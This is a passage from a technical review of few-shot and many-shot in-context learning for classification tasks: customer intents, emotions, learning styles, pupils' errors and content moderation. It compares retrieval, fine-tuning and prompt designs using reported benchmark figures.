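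Question: Why won't my new card activate?
Label:
```

The retrieved examples also serve as a shortlist of labels. If none of them has the right label, the model can answer correctly only by generating a label name that does not appear in the prompt.

The last step turns every output into a valid label, which prevents the parse failures that distorted the news experiment. But it can also make a meaningless output look like a confident answer. Milios and colleagues report that few outputs fell outside the label set, and that the number shrank as they added examples.

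### Scores against fine-tuning and nearest neighbour

The table gives accuracy in percent, first with five labelled questions per intent in the pool and then with ten. The nearest-neighbour method copies the label of the most similar question in the pool, without using a language model. For the fine-tuned comparison, the researchers trained small layers added to DeBERTa, a model for understanding text, on the same questions.

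| Method | BANKING77 | HWU64 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 78.4 / 85.4 | 69.9 / 75.5 | 82.5 / 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 81.5 / 88.4 | 79.8 / 86.9 | 91.9 / 95.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, 20 examples | 86.4 / 89.5 | 87.6 / 87.8 | 94.1 / 95.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, 20 examples | 87.6 / 90.6 | 88.2 / 89.8 | 96.4 / 97.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, full 4,096-token window | 89.0 / 92.1 | 90.6 / 91.7 | 97.6 / 98.2 |

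Retrieval alone accounts for much of the accuracy on BANKING77. With ten labeled questions per intent, copying the label of the nearest one is right 85% of the time. The best language model improves on this method by seven points on BANKING77 and by 16 on HWU64.

The largest model's lead over fine-tuned DeBERTa shrank by roughly half when the pool doubled, from 7.5 to 3.7 points on BANKING77 and from 10.8 to 4.8 on HWU64. Milios and colleagues say that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was enough to significantly beat the previous best results on all three datasets. That holds against ConvFiT, the best published system at the time. But on CLINC150 with ten questions per intent, this Llama 2 model led DeBERTa by 0.15 points, less than DeBERTa's score varied between training runs.

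These comparisons used a single, standard selection of questions for each dataset, so another selection might change some of the close results.

### Order, retrieval method and model size

Putting the most similar examples last worked better than putting them first for every model and dataset tested. The 13-billion-parameter OPT gained 12 points on BANKING77, from 73.6% to 85.7%, while LLaMA 65B gained less than three. Recency bias would explain this, because the label nearest to the new question is then the most likely to be right, but Milios and colleagues do not test that explanation.

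Choosing examples by embedding similarity worked better than choosing them by word matching. With BM25, a word-matching method, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 84.9% on BANKING77 and from 87.8% to 84.8% on HWU64. Training the embedding network on the task made nearest neighbour two to eight points more accurate but changed the language models' accuracy by less than three points either way. The researchers also tried more elaborate ways of selecting examples, such as giving each of the closest intents an equal number, leaving out near-duplicates, and predicting the broad domain before the intent, but none improved on taking the closest examples.

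On HWU64, the large models kept improving until the prompt was full, while OPT 13B levelled off and LLaMA 7B got somewhat worse. Milios and colleagues conclude that small models mostly can't use long prompts, but their results for Llama 2 7B are more mixed. Filling the 4,096-token window instead of using 20 examples raised its accuracy by about one to two and a half points in three of the six comparisons and hardly changed it in the others.

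### Three changes to the retrieved examples

To find out which features of the examples the models used, Milios and colleagues changed one feature at a time on HWU64 and on GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labelled with emotions.

They first replaced the label names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. All models got worse at classifying intents but still improved with more examples, so the models could learn an intent from its examples alone. Performance fell much more on emotions.

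In another version, they kept the retrieved labels but swapped each question for a different one with the same label. Accuracy on intents fell, which suggests the examples served as more than a shortlist of labels. For OPT 175B, it fell further as the prompt grew. Accuracy on emotions barely changed.

Finally, they shuffled the labels among the retrieved examples. This did the most damage on intents, and the damage grew with the number of examples. The larger model lost more accuracy than the smaller one, as in the label experiments by Wei and colleagues. Accuracy still stayed well above chance, perhaps because the names in the shortlist helped. Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little harm, but their tasks had far fewer classes. When twenty retrieved examples carry several similar labels, the model needs each question paired with its correct label.

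### Emotions and the "neutral" class

Retrieval was much less useful for GoEmotions. With ten examples per emotion, Llama 2 70B had a macro F1 of 37.8, compared with 32.3 for DeBERTa and 34.7 for SetFit, a method that fine-tunes the embedding network. SetFit's score varied by several points between random selections, so Llama's lead over it is uncertain. With five examples per emotion, the lead was clear (36.1 against 25.4).

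Nearest neighbour scored only 11. Similar questions to a bank usually have the same intent, but similar comments can express opposite feelings. The embeddings capture what a comment is about better than how its writer feels, so the retrieved examples are often irrelevant. This would also explain why swapping them for others with the same label made no difference.

All scores fell when the researchers added the class "neutral", for comments without emotion. Llama 2 70B dropped to 29.1 even with the full window, SetFit to 27.8 and DeBERTa to 25.4. The test data contained 1,605 neutral comments, and in one run "neutral" was among the three most frequently retrieved labels for only 9% of them. Neutral comments can be about anything, so they share no content that an embedding could capture. Removing all neutral examples from the pool left the score at 29.0, which suggests they had contributed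 nothing.

Some of the errors are debatable. Llama 2 labelled "I really relate to this." as "realization", but the reference label is "approval". A sarcastic comment about families being separated has the reference label "gratitude", but the model's answer, "sadness", seems closer.

### Hundreds or thousands of examples

Longer context windows made selecting examples less necessary. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) reported in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that Google's Gemini 1.5 did better at classification and text generation when given many examples instead of a few. Bertsch and colleagues also studied prompts with many examples, in open models with about 7 billion parameters, using 250 test questions per dataset and allowing only valid labels as output.

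Their main model was a version of Llama 2 adapted to a context of 80,000 tokens. Going from 10 to 1,000 randomly chosen examples raised its accuracy by an average of 37 points over five datasets. It reached 88% on BANKING77 with 1,750 examples and 89% on CLINC150 with 2,000. The original Llama 2 could fit only 100 examples for BANKING77, where it reached 56%, and 145 for CLINC150, where it reached 61%.

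Retrieval was still more accurate. The original Llama 2 got 92% of the BANKING77 questions right when BM25 filled its short window with similar examples from the full training set, which was better than the result with 1,750 random examples in the longer window. But the advantage of retrieval shrank from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500. A user can process a fixed set of examples once and store the result, whereas retrieval requires processing different examples for each question. Bertsch and colleagues therefore think a loss of up to five points may be worth accepting.

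The order of examples also mattered less in long prompts. Reordering 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as reordering ten. The exception was grouping examples by label, which lowered accuracy by 25.7 points with 1,169 CLINC150 examples. Dwivedi and Soni also grouped their eight news examples by label, but grouping changes little in short prompts with many intents, because each label appears only once or twice.

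The number of examples a model needs depends partly on the number of labels. Bertsch and colleagues measured how many examples it took to reach 95% of a model's best accuracy. The 80,000-token Llama 2 needed 75 examples on a dataset with six labels, 750 on BANKING77 and 1,000 on CLINC150. To separate the effect of the number of labels from that of the subject's difficulty, they removed a random half of the labels. The model then needed 29% of the longest prompt instead of 43% on BANKING77, and 23% instead of 50% on CLINC150. On two datasets with 50 and 68 labels, however, it needed slightly more than before.

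Stronger models gained less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, levelled off early on CLINC150, and part of their gain came from producing fewer invalid labels.

In 2024, Li, Zhang and colleagues published LongICLBench, a set of classification tasks, and found that longer prompts helped on only some of them. Bertsch and colleagues reply that the failures were already present with short prompts. Accuracy on Discovery was near zero at every length, and accuracy on TacRED fell as the number of examples rose from one to ten. Bertsch and colleagues left such tasks out of their own study, so their finding of steady improvement applies to tasks that a model can already partly do. The two studies share only one dataset, BANKING77, and accuracy on it rose with more examples in both.

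### Looking up similar examples in a long prompt

A model with 1,000 examples might combine them into a general rule for each intent, or it might find the few that resemble the new question and copy their label. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by restricting which examples the model could relate to one another. They divided 500 BANKING77 examples into blocks of 50. Each example could draw on its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt, while the new question could draw on all 500. Accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 80.0% without the restriction. The model therefore gains little from relating distant examples to one another, and most of the benefit comes from comparing the new question with the examples. The examples do need some nearby context, since accuracy fell to 18.7% when they could draw only on their own block.

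Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, approached the question from the other side, by removing examples. They ran each task twice, once without the 10% of examples least similar to the test item and once without the 10% most similar. The "sample learning ratio" compares the two scores, averaged over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

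```
ratio = average of (score without the least similar 10%)
                 / (score without the most similar 10%)
```

If a model scored 70 without the dissimilar examples and 56 without the similar ones, the ratio at that length would be 1.25. A ratio near 1 means similar examples are no more useful than dissimilar ones. BANKING77 and CLINC150 had high ratios, while summarisation and mathematics problems were close to 1. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so missing labels do not explain the difference.

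On the two intent datasets, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B did almost as well with only the closest 10% of examples as with all of them, particularly in long prompts. Removing that 10% made both models do worse at every prompt length. Users therefore gain little from paying for the other 90%.

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark on this distinction, ManyICLBench, which separately scores tasks that depend on similar examples and tasks that seem to need all the examples. The first group contains the two intent datasets and three other tasks. On this group, most of the 12 models improved as prompts grew to about 32,000 tokens, but many declined beyond that, a form of over-prompting. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 78.5 at 64,000 tokens to 65.6 at 128,000, while Qwen2 72B stayed at 77.5. So a model with a 128,000-token window may not be able to use enough examples to fill it.

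### When similar examples mislead

Later work supports retrieval for intents. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, including two that reason before they answer, with up to 128 examples. On BANKING77, the examples most similar to the new question consistently gave better results than the least similar ones, averaged over the models. The least similar examples are a weak baseline, though, because they will rarely share the new question's intent.

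*Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) provides a harder test because it compares selected examples with random ones. Its program learns from labelled pairs of questions to predict whether both have the same intent, using only the similarity of their words and the ratio of their lengths. It then puts the five highest-scoring examples into the prompt. On 1,000 deliberately difficult BANKING77 questions, accuracy rose from 2% with random examples to 81% with selected ones for Llama 2 7B, from 61% to 90% for Qwen3 8B, and from 84% to 92% for GPT-OSS-20B, a newer open model from OpenAI.

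The learning added only 0.4 percentage points in a separate test with Qwen3 8B, where ranking the examples by word similarity alone scored 91.9% and the full method scored 92.3%. The length ratio had a weight close to zero.

On CLINC150, the same selection lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 91.6% with random examples to 84.6%. Wang and Jia suggest that word matching confuses intents such as setting a reminder and setting a timer. This is only part of the explanation. Five random examples include the right one of 150 labels only about 3% of the time, so the model must have known the labels from elsewhere, probably from a list in the prompt, and could choose the right one without help. Five examples with wrong but similar labels may then have led it away from an answer it would otherwise have given. Selection still helped weaker models on the same dataset, for example raising Llama 2 7B's score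 from 8% to 48%.

So a strong model that has the full list of labels may not need retrieved examples, and trying it without them takes little effort. Better retrieval might also help, since Milios and colleagues found that embeddings beat word matching, though they did not compare the two on CLINC150.

### Trained classifiers: accuracy, data and cost

Bertsch and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same model, Llama 2 7B, and the same test questions. For fine-tuning, they gave the model an output layer with one unit per intent and trained either all the weights (full fine-tuning) or only a small set of added weights (LoRA). With few labelled examples, prompting generally did better than LoRA. With many more examples than fit into a prompt, full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets. On CLINC150, which had the most labels, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting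 at the same number of examples.

The researchers chose the best stage of each training run by its accuracy on the test questions, which favours fine-tuning. For retrieval, they counted only the examples in the prompt, although the program could search the full training set. This favours retrieval, because a company that can search 10,000 labelled questions could also train on them.

Prompting with examples requires the model to process far more text per question than a fine-tuned classifier, which reads only the question. A BANKING77 example averages 27 tokens, so 20 retrieved examples add about 550 tokens to each question and 1,000 examples add about 27,000. If the examples stay the same for every question, they can be processed once and stored, but the model still has to attend to all of them each time. Bertsch and colleagues note that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may therefore be preferable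 to prompting with 1,000. However, one general model can serve many tasks with different prompts, which avoids the cost of running a separate classifier for each task.

Song, Naseem and Yuan (2026), in *DeepOpen*, trained a small classifier, with about 396 million parameters, on all 10,003 training questions in BANKING77. It labelled 2,899 of the 3,080 test questions correctly, or 94.1%. This was the best of three training runs, picked after the test, and the average was 94.0%. Such small differences mean little, because an earlier version got between 2,895 and 2,898 questions right depending only on numerical settings. Song and colleagues list other trained systems with accuracies from 93.9% to 94.9%. Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the dataset's labels, whose accuracy other researchers have criticised.

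For CLINC150, Song and colleagues combined four classifiers and reached 98.0% on the 150 regular intents. One of the four takes about 10 milliseconds per question on a data-centre graphics card, and all four together take about 49, not counting loading and splitting the text into tokens.

These results can't be used to rank DeepOpen against the prompts, because the 92.1% that Milios and colleagues reported for BANKING77 came from a pool of 770 labelled questions, and Bertsch and colleagues tested on 250 questions instead of 3,080. The figures do suggest that retrieval is a good choice with five or ten labelled questions per intent, and that paying for a long prompt for every customer question is hard to justify when there are a hundred or more per intent and the set of labels is stable.

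### Combining a classifier with a prompt

A cheap classifier can also decide which labels and examples the language model gets to see. Pantelidis, Randl and Henriksson (2025), in *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning*, tested such a hybrid, called CICLe. It starts with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, applied to word frequencies. The classifier gives each label a probability p(y | x), and the program keeps a set of plausible labels:

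```
C(x) = all labels y with p(y | x) >= t
```

The threshold t comes from conformal prediction. In its standard form, the program applies the classifier to labelled texts held back from training and sets t so that 95% of the correct labels pass. The set should then contain the correct label for about 95% of new texts, if they come from the same source. If only one label passes, the program returns it without using the language model. Otherwise, the prompt shows two examples for each label in the set, with the most likely label first.

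The tests covered four datasets with 4 to 27 classes, but no customer questions. CICLe needed 17% to 55% fewer examples (34% on average) than ordinary prompts with two examples per class. On GoEmotions, Llama 3.1 70B reached a macro F1 of 0.326 with CICLe and at most 0.286 without it, while the simple classifier alone reached 0.139. With the same Llama model, CICLe and the best ordinary prompts performed about equally on news topics and community questions.

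It did worse on DBpedia, with 0.960 against 0.991. A likely reason is the 95% target, which lets the correct label drop out of the prompt for up to one text in twenty. When the language model is right 99% of the time with all 14 labels in the prompt, a weaker classifier's shortlist can only lower its accuracy. A higher target would help but would also make the prompts longer.

In *Learn to Select*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a trained classifier to rerank examples instead of removing labels. Their program retrieves the 30 most similar examples, and a small fine-tuned model estimates label probabilities for each of them and for the new text. Examples score higher if their probabilities resemble those of the new text:

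```
score = 0.5 * similarity + 0.5 * (1 - JS)
```

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With eight examples in the prompt, the method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B over seven tasks from 81.6% to 84.0%. The tasks had two to five classes, so the benefit for intents is unknown. The method also needs a classifier fine-tuned on the task's training data, and that classifier might do better by itself. On AG News, the prompt reached 78.2%, while Dwivedi and Soni cite 94% for a fine-tuned BERT.

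### Questions that fit no intent

Real customers also ask questions that no intent covers. The retrieval method of Milios and colleagues cannot flag these questions, because its last step turns every output into one of the known labels.

Grote and colleagues tested whether prompted models can detect such questions. They hid up to 60% of the intents in BANKING77, HWU64 and CLINC150 and treated questions about the hidden intents as unknown. For each question, they gave four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters the five most similar examples from a pool with five questions per known intent. With what they call an implicit prompt, the model had to name the intent or answer "unknown" if unsure. With an explicit prompt, it only had to decide whether the question was an outlier, so sorting the remaining questions would take a second prompt.

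With a fifth of the intents hidden, the implicit prompt had higher precision, meaning that a larger share of the questions it flagged were truly unknown. The explicit prompt had higher recall and F1. It missed fewer unknown questions but also flagged more ordinary ones. A bank that passes flagged questions to its staff has to weigh the extra work against the wrong answers customers would otherwise get. It is unclear whether including examples of unknown questions helps, because Grote and colleagues report in one place that the explicit prompt had the best recall and F1 without them, and in another that adding them improved both.

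Overall, the models did about as well as three classifiers that were trained on the same few examples and rejected questions when their confidence was too low. To compare the two groups' errors, Grote and colleagues took a majority vote within each group and calculated a correlation that is 1 if both groups fail on exactly the same questions and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The correlation was 0.50 for questions with known intents but only 0.14 for those with unknown intents. Running both groups and having a person check the questions on which they disagree could therefore catch errors that either would make alone, though the researchers did not test this.

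Their unknown questions came from hidden intents. A question about a hidden banking intent still resembles the other banking questions, so it is probably harder to spot than a request for a recipe. They left out CLINC150's own out-of-scope questions, which would have been a useful check. The short prompt may also have caused false alarms, because "unknown" is a sensible answer when none of the five retrieved examples has the right label, even if the intent is on the bank's list.

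## Learning styles and pupils' errors: categories that are hard to read from text

To label a student's learning style or the reason for a pupil's error, a model has to make a judgement about a person from indirect signs. Students who write similar messages may prefer to learn in different ways, and pupils may give the same wrong answer for different reasons. By contrast, bank customers who ask similar questions usually want the same thing.

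Low scores on such classes have at least three possible causes. The text may lack the evidence, the experts who labeled it may disagree, or the prompt may not show where one class ends and the next begins. Better examples can make a boundary clearer, but they can't add evidence that is missing from a text, and if experts disagree, the examples can only teach the model one side's reading.

### Learning styles in conversations with a chatbot

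Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026), in *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could infer students' learning styles from conversations. They used three dimensions of the Felder-Silverman model, each with two classes:

- Active learners like to try things out, while reflective learners prefer to think them through first.
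- Sensing learners prefer facts and concrete methods, while intuitive learners prefer ideas and possibilities.
- Sequential learners work step by step, while global learners want to see the whole first.

Each student worked with a chatbot on an open problem in an area such as cybersecurity or game development, and wrote at least ten meaningful messages. The labels came from a questionnaire with eleven questions per dimension. Each student's label on a dimension was the side with the higher score, so a student who scored 6 to 5 got the same label as one who scored 11 to 0. After exclusions, 153 of 270 students remained.

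The researchers divided the students into five groups. Each group served once as the test set, and 60 conversations chosen at random from the other four groups were used as examples, so no student was both an example and a test case in the same round. The models also classified the same test groups without examples.

Both models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The study is still a good example of how a model can fail in a way that isn't visible from its score.

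### Why weighted F1 looked acceptable

The table gives the scores in percent, first without examples and then with 60. Balanced accuracy is the average recall of the two classes, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model and dimension | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, active or reflective | 54 → 55 | 54 → 54 | 59 → 55 |
| GPT-4o, sensing or intuitive | 68 → 63 | 57 → 42 | 56 → 49 |
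| GPT-4o, sequential or global | 62 → 50 | 56 → 41 | 58 → 46 |
| Gemini, active or reflective | 40 → 45 | 38 → 44 | 51 → 52 |
| Gemini, sensing or intuitive | 68 → 67 | 52 → 50 | 53 → 52 |
| Gemini, sequential or global | 56 → 58 | 47 → 51 | 52 → 53 |

On the second dimension, with examples in the prompt, GPT-4o recognised 112 of the 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones. Its F1 was 0.85 for the sensing class and zero for the intuitive class. The weighted F1 of 0.63 makes this result look better than it is because the sensing class is about three times as large; macro F1 is only 0.42. A program that always answered "sensing" would have scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on weighted F1, macro F1 and accuracy (74.5% against 73%).

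The examples made GPT-4o favor the larger classes even more. With them, it found none of the 39 intuitive learners, down from 11, and 4 of the 55 global learners, down from 13. Majority label bias is a plausible explanation, because a random set of 60 conversations would contain about 45 from sensing learners. The researchers say they represented the classes as evenly as the distribution allowed, but they don't give the counts and did not correct for label bias.

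The two classes on the first dimension were nearly the same size, so class imbalance can't explain the change in GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o labelled 20% of the students active without examples and 64% with them, while its balanced accuracy fell from 59% to 55%. The examples led it to label more students active without making it better at distinguishing the two classes.

### Whether the text contains the evidence

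Researchers dispute whether students learn more when teaching matches their learning style. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, combined 21 studies of styles such as visual and auditory learning and found a small average benefit from matching (0.31 standard deviations). But only 26% of the learning measures showed the pattern the theory requires, in which at least two groups each do better with teaching that matches their style, and most of the studies were of low quality. *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), which draws on 17 meta-analyses, reports an effect of only 0.04.

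Neither result directly concerns the three dimensions in the chatbot study, and Zamanifard and colleagues do not claim that learning styles are fixed traits. But even if the questionnaire measures a real preference, a short conversation about cybersecurity may not reveal it. The researchers could have checked this by training a classifier on the conversations, but they did not. If the trained classifier had also failed, that would have suggested that the conversations lacked the evidence.

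Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, predicted personality from 518 interviews of about 15 minutes each and compared the predictions with the speakers' scores on a short personality questionnaire. They prompted GPT-4.1 Mini without examples, fine-tuned two other models, and fitted a regression to embeddings of the interviews. No method's predictions correlated above 0.26 with the questionnaire scores for any trait, so they explained at most 7% of the variation in those scores.

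If training on hundreds of labelled interviews doesn't work, a few dozen examples in a prompt probably won't either. The interviews could still contain more evidence, because a few hundred cases are a small training set and answers to a short questionnaire are a noisy measure of personality.

A model can also be consistent without being right. Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, reports that three models gave very stable answers when they rated the same interviews repeatedly, but the correlations between those answers and the questionnaire scores were at most 0.27.

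### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall shares of each label but assigned the labels independently, p_e:

```
kappa = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse. GPT-4o's answers for sensing and intuitive learners show why the correction matters. With examples, the model called 151 of the 153 students sensing, and the questionnaire called 114 of them sensing:

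```
p_o   = 112/153                               = 0.732
p_e   = (114/153)(151/153) + (39/153)(2/153)  = 0.739
kappa = (0.732 - 0.739) / (1 - 0.739)         = -0.03
```

So GPT-4o agreed with the questionnaire on 73% of the students, and this was slightly worse than chance.

Two experts who sorted pupils' errors into six categories had almost the same raw agreement, 71%, but their kappa was 0.59. They regularly used more categories, so chance agreement was only about 30%.

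### Why a pupil got the answer wrong

Those experts took part in a study by Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), *Agreement Is Not Validity*. The material was transcribed online mathematics tutoring, and the task was to explain a pupil's unsuccessful answer. The codebook has five kinds of error and a sixth label for cases that the transcript leaves open:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The pupil doesn't know or reports a technical problem |
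| Misattribution | The pupil uses numbers or context from another problem |
| Operator selection | The pupil multiplies, say, when the problem needs division |
| Conceptual gap | The pupil has a wrong mathematical idea, such as 0 × n = n |
| Procedural slip | The method is right but the execution is wrong |
| Not applicable | The transcript doesn't contain enough information |

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 100 answers, deliberately including many from categories that are hard to distinguish. All three models received the same prompt, with the full codebook and 17 expert-checked examples. Each model classified every answer three times, and the researchers used the majority label.

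The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts' final labels. Kappa between pairs of models was 0.76 to 0.78. Against the experts, it was 0.60 for Gemini, 0.56 for Claude and 0.52 for GPT. With only 100 items, these differences are too small to rank the models. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.57, which was no better than Gemini alone.

Changing the model and increasing its reasoning together brought no gain either. Gemini 3.6 Flash at its maximum reasoning setting reached 0.594, compared with 0.597 for Gemini 3.5 Flash at its default. Because both the model and the amount of reasoning changed, this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

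The models all tended to diagnose conceptual gaps. They gave that label to 61% of the procedural slips, although there were only six of these, and to 35% of the answers that the experts considered impossible to diagnose. In one such case, a pupil got two steps of a division right before the answer broke off. The experts declined to diagnose an error, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

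The study didn't test the models without the 17 examples, so their effect is unclear. They may have raised agreement with the experts, or they may have led all three models to make the same mistakes. The shared prompt is one reason to be careful about attributing the models' agreement to similar training. Running the models without the examples, and again with a different set, would help separate these explanations.

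### The limit set by disagreement among experts

The two experts first labelled all 100 answers independently and disagreed on 29. A classifier that matched one expert on every answer would have scored only 71% against the other, however good the examples in its prompt were.

The experts then discussed the 29 answers and settled on final labels without seeing the models' labels. Cohn and colleagues note that the models agreed with these final labels about as often as the experts had initially agreed with each other. This comparison makes the models look better than they are. If each discussion ended with one of the two original labels, an expert's first judgement matched the final label on 85 or 86 answers on average, a kappa of about 0.8. The models' agreement with the final labels was well below that. This second comparison favours the experts, because they helped create the final labels,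 but it suggests that disagreement between the experts doesn't explain all of the models' errors.

The experts labelled 21 answers "not applicable" because the transcript lacked the evidence for a diagnosis. The models gave only 40% of those answers this label, even though the codebook explained it. Examples cannot supply the evidence, but they might teach a model to recognise when it is missing.

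### Written definitions and worked examples

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested definitions and examples separately on messages that participants had written in economics experiments. One task was to decide whether a message contained a promise. The other two were to judge how many steps of strategic thinking a message showed. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the other players, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

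The researchers started with a one-line description of the classes. They then added the worked examples from the human coders' instructions, the full written instructions with background and theory, or both. The table shows GPT 5.4's accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Promises (2 classes, 21 examples) | Voting game (4 levels, 13 examples) | Coordination games (6 levels, 5 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
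| One line | 73 | 47 | 50 |
| One line and examples | 90 | 85 | 70 |
| Full instructions | 74 | 81 | 81 |
| Full instructions and examples | 88 | 84 | 82 |

Definitions and examples could partly replace each other. In the voting game, either one alone raised accuracy by more than 30 points, and using both added little. For promises, only the examples helped, presumably because the model knew what a promise is but not which borderline messages the coders counted as one. In the coordination games, the written instructions worked better than the examples, perhaps because five examples can't cover six levels. The tasks used different numbers of examples, so the results can't show whether strategic thinking is harder to convey by example than promises are.

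Çelebi and Penczynski scored the model only on messages that both human coders had labelled the same way. This largely removes disagreement between coders as a cause of errors, but it also removes many of the difficult cases, so the accuracies apply to the clearer messages. The two coders had initially agreed only moderately about promises (0.48 on a scale similar to kappa).

### A boundary that only examples made clear

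Vanacore and Kizilcec, who also worked on the pupil-error study, had earlier compared prompts with different numbers of examples, which that study did not do. In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025), they had six models sort teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons into six "talk moves" or none. All prompts contained definitions, and some added one example per move, three per move, or all the examples from the human coders' manual.

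With all the examples, kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.58 for Claude 4.5 Opus and from 0.38 to 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kappa for GPT-5 and o3 changed by only a few hundredths in either direction. The human coders reached a kappa above 0.90, so disagreement among experts can't explain why the models did so much worse.

Much of Claude's improvement came from one move, "Keeping Everyone Together", which is defined as prompting students to listen actively and directing their attention to one another. The manual also counts remarks such as "Go ahead.", "Shelly?" and "Are you finished?", which few readers would guess from the definition. Claude found 13% of these moves without examples, 11% with one example, 24% with three and 55% with the full list of 18. The examples showed which remarks count where the definition did not, but Claude needed many of them.

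Other categories remained hard to separate. Claude found nearly every case of "Pressing for Reasoning", but at least three quarters of the remarks it gave that label belonged elsewhere, whether or not the prompt included examples. The manual labels "How did you know?" as "Pressing for Reasoning" and "How did you solve it?" as "Pressing for Accuracy". A rule that explains the difference might help more than another pair of similar questions.

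### When definitions and examples conflict

Experts who settle a disagreement by changing a definition also need to update the examples. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested older open models on three sets of political texts with up to 49 classes. They attached each definition to the name of a different class. Without examples, Mistral 7B followed the new definitions for only 3% to 13% of the texts and kept to the original labels for 21% to 56%.

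Examples had a stronger effect. When the prompt contained retrieved examples with the old labels, Mistral's F1 against the new definitions was about 0.02. Relabelling the same examples to match the new definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. Swapping whole definitions is more drastic than most real revisions, but the result suggests outdated examples can override a new rule. Content moderators run the same risk when they revise a written policy.

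With the original labels, retrieved examples clearly beat definitions alone on two of the three datasets, but random examples lowered scores on all three. Copying the most common label among the retrieved texts gave 74% to 93% of Mistral's gain on those two datasets. Retrieval is less promising for learning styles because students with different preferences can have conversations about the same topic, just as similar comments in GoEmotions can express different emotions.

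### Telling the causes apart

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to estimate how many of a model's errors come from the task itself. They asked two education students to label a small sample with the same instructions as the model. If people get a share h of the items wrong and the model gets a share m wrong, the formula attributes this much of the model's error to the task:

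```
task error = h * m / (h + m)
```

Xu and colleagues apply the method separately to small errors, which are off by one level on an ordered scale, and to larger ones. In four educational tasks, GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the estimated task error hardly changed. Better prompts, including ones with examples, also had little effect on it. They conclude that better models and prompts mainly reduce model-specific errors.

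The formula produces much of this result by itself. Suppose people get 10% of the items wrong and the model's error rate falls from 40% to 20%. The estimated task error falls only from 8% to 6.7%, so nearly the whole improvement counts as the model's, whatever caused it. The estimate is also not a lower limit, since it approaches zero as the model's error rate does.

Their practical advice, which is more useful, is to add examples when a model confuses neighbouring levels and to rewrite the definitions when it makes larger errors. In one task, the model had to rate how far a teacher's reply built on a pupil's sentence. When people made errors on this task, they were mostly off by one level, and tuning the prompt with 200 labelled examples helped considerably. In another task, on tutors' moves, people more often made larger errors, and changing the prompt hardly helped. With only four tasks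 as evidence, the advice is a reasonable guess about where examples will help. A small test with and without examples would settle the question for a particular task.

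## Moderating posts: written rules against examples

Social media platforms have written rules for what users may post and archives of posts that moderators have labelled. A prompt can include either the rules or some of the labelled posts as examples. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on posts from Bluesky. Their best model did equally well with the rules and with typical examples, but several others flagged far too many harmless posts when given examples.

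### Four sets of Bluesky posts

The researchers collected four sets of 1,000 posts containing text, images or both. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements.

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Uniform sample of the whole platform | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
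| Safe | Posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets | 0% |

The two annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.81), but they were not professional moderators. They also judged each post without seeing the surrounding conversation, which can determine whether a reply is an insult or a joke.

The baseline is Bluesky's own moderation system. An image classifier applies six of the system's labels, for sexual content, nudity, gore and self-harm, when a score passes a fixed threshold. Human moderators assign the other three: "rude", "intolerance" and "threat". The system scores zero on the near-moderated posts because the researchers picked posts it had not labelled, so only the random posts allow a fair comparison.

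The full policy prompt had three parts: a one-sentence definition of each label, Bluesky's community guidelines, and detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts. Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions for its human moderators, so the researchers had a language model write many of the detailed rules from the image classifier's documentation. These rules helped more consistently than the guidelines, roughly halving the share of posts flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%.

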